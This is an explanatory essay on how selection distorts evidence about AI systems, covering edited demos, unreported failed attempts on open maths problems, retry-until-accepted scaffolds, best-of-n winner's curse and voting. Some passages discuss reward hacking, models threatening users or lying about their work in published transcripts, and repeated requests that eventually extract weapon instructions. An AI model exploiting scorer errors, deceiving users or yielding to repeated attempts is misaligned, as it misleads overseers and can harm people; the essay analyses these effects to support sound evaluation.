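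Google had published most of this itself, on the same day as the video. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, gives many of the prompts. Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door when shown a picture of a fist. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after seeing three hand shapes together with the words "Hint: it's a game." It got two worked examples before it had to follow a ball under three cups. Chen concedes that Gemini won't always follow the cups correctly and that swapping two empty ones sometimes causes errors, but doesn't say how often.

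So a careful reader could learn that the video was edited, but not how often the model failed. The video had 1.6 million views, and few of the people who watched it will have read a post for developers. The National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed what Gemini could do and how fast. Google agreed to unlist the video but left it viewable alongside the explanatory post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The Division didn't rule on the merits.

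### AI results in mathematics

Selection seems likely to matter least in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a proof and accepts almost nothing that is wrong. A proof that passes is valid however many attempts came before it, so someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true can ignore the failures. Someone deciding whether to spend money on an AI attempt at another conjecture needs to know how often attempts failed.

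The mathematician Terence Tao writes that "successes are announced and failures are not" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He adds that companies and users often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

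In an earlier post, Tao pointed out that people who make no progress on an open problem have little reason to report it, and that the reports they do make are less likely to go viral. These effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI solves 2% of the problems people give it, that they report 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, and that ten times as many people see a report of a success as a report of a failure. Of 1,000 attempts, people would then report 18 successes and 49 failures, but about 79% of the reports a typical reader saw would be of successes.

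The 2% is close to an early measurement of AI's success rate on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. There are hundreds of these problems, which vary enormously in difficulty and have become a popular target for AI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on them, set up by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which 1% to 2% of attempts had succeeded.

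A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked the same day that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without a solution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown: "And yes we did try other major problems without success." The price is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried. If it had tried 200 at $2,000 each, the ten solutions would have cost $40,000 apiece.

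Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and try to supply the denominator. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof that passed a Lean checker. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

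By the $3/n$ rule, no successes in 68 tries leaves room for an average success rate of up to 4.4%. The conjectures differ in difficulty, but that doesn't weaken the bound, because for any given average rate a complete failure is most likely when all the conjectures are equally hard. GPT-6 Astra's score of 2.9% falls below 4.4%, so on these totals alone any one of the other models could be as good. (A model with a true average of 2.9% would score zero up to 13% of the time.)

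In the same run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The software had calculated the model's spending at a cheaper model's prices and so let it spend $405. A company making a showcase would have opened with this result, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the model had gone over the spending limit.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with varying budgets and setups, and reported the results separately from the score. The table lists every conjecture the model resolved at least once. The last column gives the range of success rates compatible with each record at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were equivalent, which is only approximately true.

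| Erdős problem | Resolved in | Cost of each resolution | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
| 1 (the 1931 conjecture) | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 | 1% to 91% |

The model resolves a couple of the conjectures nearly every time and most of them rarely or never, so the 3% score isn't its chance of resolving each one. Its results on Problems 74 and 126 are strong evidence of a repeatable ability, while its results on 548 and 571 show only that it can resolve them.

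A further 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures all failed. That puts the average success rate on them below about 2%, but each conjecture got only two to five attempts, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of 63%, so the model may well be able to solve some of the 56. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that a model may find an argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean, so the scores probably understate mathematical ability.

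Other projects have also published how many problems were attempted. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems gave the outcome for all of them. The system improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. The First Proof project gives AI systems batches of ten research problems whose solutions the contributors have never posted online. OpenAI (2026) published its attempts at the first batch in February and thought at least five were probably correct. For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves, and Tao reports that expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of the ten problems. That result counts the best of the four systems on each problem, so a mathematician who uses only one of them should expect to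 do somewhat worse.

On 6 October 2026, five weeks after Epoch AI announced its benchmark, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, by the count in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). That is too many to attribute to a few lucky draws, and it settles any remaining doubt about whether AI can do research mathematics. But the count again omits how many problems were attempted. Assuming every paper contains a solution, the success rate would be 37% if OpenAI had attempted 1,000 problems and under 2% if it had attempted 20,000.

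A company that discloses how many attempts its AI agents made can still mislead readers by combining different kinds of task. Suppose the agents complete 80% of one kind of research task and 25% of another. A showcase with one success of each kind would make the agents look equally reliable at both, and a single average would also hide the difference. Separate success rates would show it, but they would still depend on which tasks people chose to delegate, and people usually stop delegating tasks that the agents keep getting wrong.

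### Alarming transcripts

People who want to show that a model is dangerous also choose their examples. A safety researcher or critic may publish a transcript in which a model threatens a user, lies about its work or explains how to make a weapon. Readers should ask the same questions about it as they would about a company's video: which situations the tester tried, how many runs each one took, and whether anything is missing from the prompt. Leaving an instruction to play a villain out of the screenshot has the same effect as leaving out the rules of the guessing game.

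If the transcript is genuine and complete, it proves that the model can behave this way. If it was the only such transcript in 2,000 runs, the estimated rate is 0.05%, and a reader who concludes that the model usually threatens people makes the same mistake as a viewer who thinks Gemini always follows the cups.

A low rate would be disappointing in a product demonstration, but it is not equally reassuring when the behaviour is a threat. At a rate of 0.05%, a million similar conversations a day would produce 500 threats a day. The tester's situation may be much rarer than that in ordinary use, so the number of similar conversations has to be estimated separately. Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. By the $3/n$ rule, a developer needs about three million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, and the runs have to resemble real use.

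For some outputs, one instance is enough to act on. If a developer claims that its safeguards make weapon instructions impossible to get, one set of working instructions refutes the claim, however many tries it took. A low success rate offers little protection because someone who wants the instructions can keep asking. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, about $3/p$ tries give a 95% chance of at least one success, or about 300 tries for a model that complies 1% of the time. Limiting the number of requests and banning people who keep trying both help. An agent that can delete a company's backups is a similar case even without an attacker, since it only has to do so once.

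Transcripts of safe behavior are much weaker evidence, because a model is safe only if it behaves safely on nearly every run. Suppose a critic posts a transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions, and the developer responds with one in which the model refuses the same request. If the model complies 5% of the time, both transcripts can be genuine, and the developer would have had a 95% chance of getting a refusal on the first try.

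## Retries and automatic selection inside AI systems

A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually sees one fix, but the agent may have written six, run the project's tests on each and thrown away the five that failed. In that case, a program makes the selection before any person sees an answer. Its designers want answers that pass a test or get a high score, rather than a particular conclusion, which is what the man with the medicines wanted. How much the surviving answer shows therefore depends on how often wrong answers also pass or score well.

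### Retrying until a checker accepts

A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects an answer. It can be a proof checker, another language model, or a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Its *false acceptance rate* is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose a scaffold generates up to *n* answers and returns the first one that the checker accepts. Let $p$ be the probability that one try is correct, $t$ the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. A try is then both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$. The first acceptance comes on try *k* with probability $(1-s)^{k-1}s$, and an accepted answer is correct with probability $a/s$. Adding up over *n* tries gives

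$$P(\text{the system returns a correct answer}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a limit that more retries can't raise. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that generates all *n* answers and then returns one of the accepted ones at random.

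The table applies the formula to a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Tries allowed | 20% task: returns a right answer | 20% task: returns a wrong answer | 2% task: returns a right answer | 2% task: returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 7% | 39% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 11% | 60% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 16% | 84% |

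If a model solves a task 20% of the time, retrying is a large improvement over a single unchecked answer. At 2%, retrying still produces more right answers, but it mostly replaces "no answer found" with a wrong answer that passed a check.

The ceilings follow from a likelihood ratio. The checker is nine times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4 on the easier task and from 1:49 to 9:49 on the harder one. The multiplier is the same on the first try and the hundredth, so a reader who knows the model's success rate on a task can ignore the number of discarded tries.

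### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

Readers rarely know the success rate, and when they don't, the number of tries matters a good deal. Suppose a system works on equal numbers of the two tasks and the reader can't tell which is which. An answer that the checker accepts on the first try is right 53% of the time, compared with 44% on the fifth try and 32% on the tenth.

An answer accepted on a late try is less likely to be right because the tasks that still need an attempt are mostly hard ones. The model starts afresh each time and is no worse at the tenth attempt than at the first. After nine tries, the checker has accepted something for 93% of the easier tasks but only 67% of the harder ones, so 83% of the tasks that reach a tenth try are hard. Nine rejections are therefore evidence that a task is hard, which lowers the odds that the next answer is right. Acceptance then multiplies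 those lower odds by 9. If some of the tasks were impossible for the model, the share of right answers among late acceptances would eventually fall towards zero.

Real tasks vary in difficulty at least this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 competition maths problems. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

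In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made an early measurement of how resampling affects wrong acceptances, using models of that time such as Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They generated at least 200 programs for each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the exercise's original unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check which of those programs really worked. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program converted every number to an integer and still passed, because the original tests contained only integers.

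The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain that most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones dropped out early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't find a reason for the difference.

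They also worked out when a system should give up if computing is free but a wrong program does harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. The two-task example shows why. Answers accepted on the third try are right 48% of the time, so the system should stop after two tries if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, accepting answers is worthwhile only if at least 80% of them are right, and even those accepted on the first try are right far less often than that.

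The ceiling also limits how much retrying can help a cheap model match a stronger one. If the strong model's first answers are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't match its accuracy, however many tries it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o.

Iyengar found, however, that stronger models' wrong HumanEval programs were more likely to pass the original tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, but their main comparison is of the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Both findings can be true. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass,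 while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept every right program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

### What mathematicians found in the accepted answers

The most direct evidence on late acceptances comes from human review in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The model Qwen3-8B answered each of a set of maths problems up to eight times, and a checker compared each final answer with a reference answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took before the checker had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then judged 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from.

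| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that the mathematicians judged false |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 or 4 | 35% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% |

With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but an increase to 49% is very unlikely to be. "False" here has to include answers that reach the right final number through unsound reasoning, since a checker that compares only final answers can't detect them. Rao and colleagues print examples of such lucky guesses, including one that turns into gibberish before giving 2.414. These guesses may not bother someone who needs only the number, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the argument or train another model on it.

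The grouping left out any problem on which every attempt passed, so the first group excludes the easiest problems. This probably makes the 28% higher than the rate for ordinary first-try acceptances.

Two language models that judged larger samples from the same groups also found a higher share of false answers after more attempts, but a lower share overall. The stricter model rejected 12%, 18% and 24% of answers as the number of attempts rose. An automatic second check would have detected the trend but missed about half of the false answers.

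Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false acceptances rises with every additional failure before the single success. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer, that it is equally easy to fool on every problem, and that nothing is known beforehand about the model's success rate. Real checkers are easier to fool on some problems than on others, which can make the rise steeper or flatter.

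Repeating the check doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds of correctness by only 1.8. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts barely changed this multiplier, because the judges shared many errors. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Taking the majority of nine verdicts there cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions the system got right by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate answers.

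### Checkers that never accept a wrong answer

If the false acceptance rate is zero, then $s = a$, the ceiling becomes 100%, and the formula simplifies to $1-(1-tp)^n$. Retries then do no harm, as with the proofs checked in Lean. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it was given, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

False rejections do much less harm than false acceptances, because the system can try again. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time, and a filter rejects every wrong answer and accepts 90% of correct ones. The system then has an 84% chance of delivering a solution within 100 tries and a 97% chance within 200. If the filter rejected half of the correct answers instead, the system would need nearly twice as many tries to do as well, but any answer it delivered would still be correct.

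A system that gets only one try can't replace an answer it rejects. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that fixes bugs in real software, submitting the agent's single attempt unchecked resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if a language model rated it more likely right than wrong resolved 25.1%, because the filter threw away good fixes.

Most checkers are imperfect, and how good they need to be depends on how hard the task is. The table gives the ceiling $a/s$ for a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers.

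| False acceptance rate | Task solved 20% of the time | Task solved 2% of the time | Task solved 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 16% | 1% |
| 1% | 96% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Readers can trust the answers a checker accepts only if its false acceptance rate is well below the model's success rate. A test suite that accepts one in a hundred wrong programs is fine for routine work. But if a model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries, the same suite would accept about ten wrong programs for every right one. This is why long automatic searches are convincing in formal mathematics and much less so in fields where the only available checker is another model.

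### Keeping the highest-scored answer

Many systems have no pass-or-fail test for answers, so they use best-of-*n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring answer. The score often comes from a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers, usually from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers can add best-of-*n* selection to almost any model without training that model further.

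The winning answer's score is too high on average, even if the scorer has no bias. Each score is the answer's true quality plus some error, and an answer is more likely to win if its error is positive. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal curve:

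$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{average quality} + (\text{score} - \text{average score}) \times \frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}$$

Here $V_q$ is the variance of quality among the candidates and $V_e$ is the variance of the scoring error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is error. If the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, its variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the lead reflects higher quality.

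The table shows the equal-variance case, in units of one standard deviation of quality.

| Candidates | Winner's lead according to its score | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection still works, because the winner's true lead grows with the number of candidates, but it is a mistake to read the winner's score as a measurement of its quality. In the earlier case, all the scores measured one quantity, so a reader could subtract a known increase. Here each answer has its own quality, so correcting the score requires knowing how large the scoring errors are compared with the real differences among the candidates.

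### Scores that systems give themselves

Some scaffolds use scores to improve themselves. The model rewrites its own instructions, and the scaffold tests the new versions on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran such loops with Qwen models, which wrote four new versions in each round. They compared the scores with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

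When a loop used 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on the held-out questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The loops reused the same questions in every round, as most such systems do.

Most of the proposed rewrites were harmful. In runs where the researchers measured every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. A loop that keeps whatever scores better can therefore show measured gains while the instructions get worse. If a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current instructions and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will look better 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 2.6 points in those cases.

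Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but over whole runs none reliably beat keeping any rewrite that scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions separately, on 64 questions the loop had never used, was a better correction. It removed the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### A good scorer can be a poor chooser

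Developers often test a scorer by checking how well its scores agree with human judgements across many questions, which can be the wrong test when the scorer is used to choose among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question.

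The difference arises because some questions get better answers than others from every model. Much of a scorer's overall correlation can come from identifying those questions, which doesn't help it choose among four answers to one question. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same question identical scores 67% of the time, which left the choice between them to chance. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its choices captured 21% of the possible improvement over random selection.

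GPT-5 was much better at picking the better of two answers when it compared them directly than when it scored each separately. On 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement, while separate scoring captured 21%. However, 500 of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In the main test, the candidates came from two models with different instructions, so the result may not hold exactly for several answers from one model.

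Choosing the highest-scoring answer can do better or worse than a simple accept-or-reject check. Iyengar compared the two using a score that combined many weaker checkers. On the competition maths problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' accept-or-reject verdicts. On the science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. As *n* grows, the success rate of choosing the top score approaches the share of right answers among the very highest scores, so the method can do poorly if the scorer is unreliable there, even if it is reliable in the middle of its range.

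### When more candidates make the choice worse

In experiments with reward models, quality often rises at first and then falls as the number of candidates grows, but the winner's curse formula predicts that more candidates always help, if only a little.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with an artificial setup, because human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then let a small one choose the best of *n* answers and looked up what the large one thought of the winner. Its score followed the curve

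$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

The quantity $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with *n*, the decline is slow. If 19 candidates gave the best result, for example, it would take about 8,100 to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on data up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

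A decline of this kind means that some assumption behind the winner's curse formula fails. Larger scoring errors on unusual answers would be enough to cause it, since a search through many candidates finds more of those answers. People often call the result *reward hacking*, meaning that the selected answer scores well because of the scorer's mistakes.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple account for questions with right and wrong answers. The system returns a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of many draws from a normal curve lies at roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log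 n}$. With few candidates the means decide the contest, and with many the standard deviations do. So if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the wrong ones eventually win. They catch up at about $n^\star$ candidates, where

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

The turning point $n^\star$ is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, $n^\star$ is about 3,000 candidates when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and about 7 when it is 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide, especially at small *n*, but it shows why a short trial can mislead a developer. Going from one candidate to two improves the results whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but a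 developer can't infer from that improvement what will happen at 500.

Yano and colleagues checked the condition with six reward models, which scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Right answers had higher average scores. The scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, though one reward model was mostly an exception. The researchers also propose fitting two normal curves to the scores so far, treating the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stopping generation once the estimated turning point has passed. With the reward model most prone to the problem, this raised accuracy where more candidates would have lowered it. It can't help where more candidates keep improving the result.

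The fall can be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model generate up to 512 answers per question on three sets of reasoning problems, and used an open reward model to choose among them. They also tested a remedy they call caution, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. The system lowers a new answer's score when this prediction is far off, because the answer is then probably unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

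| Problems | Reward model, best result at any *n* | Reward model, 512 candidates | Reward model with caution, 512 candidates | Caution alone, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows results for a rule that ignores the reward model's score and keeps the most typical answer. At 512 candidates, this rule did best on two of the three sets, so using the reward model's scores made the choice worse there. The writing model and the reward models were small, and better ones should allow selection from more candidates before results decline.

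In theoretical work, *Best-of-Majority* (2025) concludes that extra candidates can reduce quality when the reward model is inaccurate, and that the best number depends on the problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) agrees that a larger *n* makes the reward model more likely to be wrong about the winning answer. But it proves that best-of-*n* is close to optimal, up to a constant factor, if the goal is to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, whereas earlier work had found it suboptimal for average quality. A very bad answer counts as only one loss in the comparisons but can lower an average a lot. If a company reports how often people prefer its system's answers, that figure may therefore show little sign of rare, serious failures.

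### Selection during training

Even a model's first answer, with no scaffold and no retries, is the product of selection, because developers usually also train chatbots with reward models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The trained model therefore tends to write on its first try the kind of answer that best-of-*n* would pick from several.

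Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning exploit a scorer's mistakes in similar ways. Gao and colleagues compared them at equal scores from a small reward model and found that the scores from a large one were broadly similar, rising and then falling in both cases. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two models' scores but reached a higher peak score from the large model.

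Training with a reward model can make an answer's persuasive features weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names a source in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a named source a likelihood ratio of 3. If the people whose preferences trained the reward model liked sources but rarely looked them up, the trained model might name one in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The ratio would fall to about 1.2, even though there would be no discarded answers for the user to ask to see.

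Readers who measure answer rates on the trained model don't need to correct further for the training, because those rates already reflect it. They can go wrong if they rely instead on impressions from elsewhere, such as the experience that people who give detailed sources have usually read them.

Developers can also train a model directly on its own selected answers. Rao and colleagues had a model generate several solutions to each maths problem, then trained it to prefer one that a checker accepted over one that the checker rejected. With Llama-3.1-8B, generating 16 solutions per problem produced three times as many training pairs as generating two. The average score on five maths tests rose from 17.9% before this training to 21.7% with two solutions per problem and 20.7% with 16. The difference between two and 16 is small, but it gives no sign that generating more solutions helped. Rao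 and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses among the additional accepted solutions, which taught the model to imitate bad reasoning. They also argue that training on solutions the model would rarely write changes the model more, which makes training less stable.

### Products that sample in parallel

Some products run a model several times in parallel on one question and show a single answer. In the GPT-5 system card, the document released with the model, OpenAI describes the "pro" version as the ordinary reasoning model in "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". Test-time compute is the computing a system does while answering, rather than during training. The phrase doesn't specify how many answers the system generates, or whether it picks one, takes a vote or combines several into a new answer.

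OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5 in the parallel setting, because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. It was more cautious with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It still generally relied on the ordinary model's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run in the parallel setting, but it tested Pro separately in certain cases where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

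Whether the plain model's test results apply to a product depends on the product's selection rule. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers to some request, and the product generates eight answers and shows one. If the rule always selected the most detailed answer, it might pick the dangerous one whenever it appeared, which would raise the rate to about 8%. A rule that always selected a safe answer would reduce the rate almost to zero. Both products use the same model, so tests of the model alone can't distinguish them.

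The selection rule also determines how much the user gains. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does, in a single attempt, and 99.2% within four attempts. A product that made four attempts and always chose a correct answer when it had one would score 99.2%, while one that chose among the four at random would stay at 88.0%. OpenAI offers a GPT-6 Astra Pro to its Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, but the announcement's section on availability doesn't explain how the Pro version produces its answers.

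Someone who asks such a product a question once has one draw from the product, and the usual likelihood ratio applies if it uses the product's answer rates. Errors come from confusing the product's answers with the model's. If a model answers "yes" 30% of the time and a hidden rule returns "yes" whenever at least one of eight answers is "yes", the product will answer "yes" 94% of the time. A user who regenerated the answer ten times would see "yes" almost every time and could easily conclude that the model was sure, even though most of the model's answers had been "no".

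## Voting across repeated answers

A product that takes a vote among its eight answers, instead of looking for a single "yes", will usually return the model's most common answer. The best-known way to do this is *self-consistency*, which has three steps:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, and each time the model writes out a chain of reasoning.
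2. The system extracts the final answer from each chain and ignores the rest.
3. It counts matching answers and returns the most frequent one.

If five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 24 and 18, the system returns 18, even if the three chains that agree reached it in different ways. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't work directly on essays.

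Researchers at Google introduced self-consistency in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which using 40 chains per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on the GSM8K school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting helps most when the wrong answers differ from one another. The correct answer can then win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time.

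Newer versions don't count every chain equally. Some weight each vote by the model's confidence in it. Suppose three chains answer 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two answer 15 with a confidence of 0.9 each. A plain vote returns 12, but a weighted vote returns 15, by 1.8 to 1.5. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, instead keep the beginning of a chain, have the model write the rest again, and give an answer more weight the more often it reappears. Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, this method matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

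### Every draw counts

Voting resists cherry-picking because it counts every draw. Each "no" makes it harder for "yes" to win, whereas the man with the medicines ignored every "no". The table compares the two rules for the model that answers "yes" to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, assuming independent draws.

| Draws | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" shown if any draw says "yes" | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" that wins the vote |
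|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 1.02 | 11.8 |

Extra draws make a picked "yes" nearly worthless, but they make a winning "yes" stronger.

People can still cherry-pick whole votes. Someone who repeats a five-answer vote up to ten times, stopping when "yes" wins, can get a "yes" vote to show for 83% of false claims. This lowers the likelihood ratio of that "yes" back to 1.2. Trying several wordings and reporting the vote on one of them weakens the evidence in a similar way.

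### What a vote converges to

A vote estimates which answer the model gives most often, and more draws make that estimate more reliable without making the answer more likely to be true. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of draws grows, the accuracy of a vote on any one question tends to 1 if the model's most common answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong.

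Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong answers, at 20% each. On the second, every mistake is the same wrong answer. A vote among five answers is right 51% of the time on the first question and 32% on the second. Accuracy on the second question falls to 15% with 25 answers and about 2% with 101.

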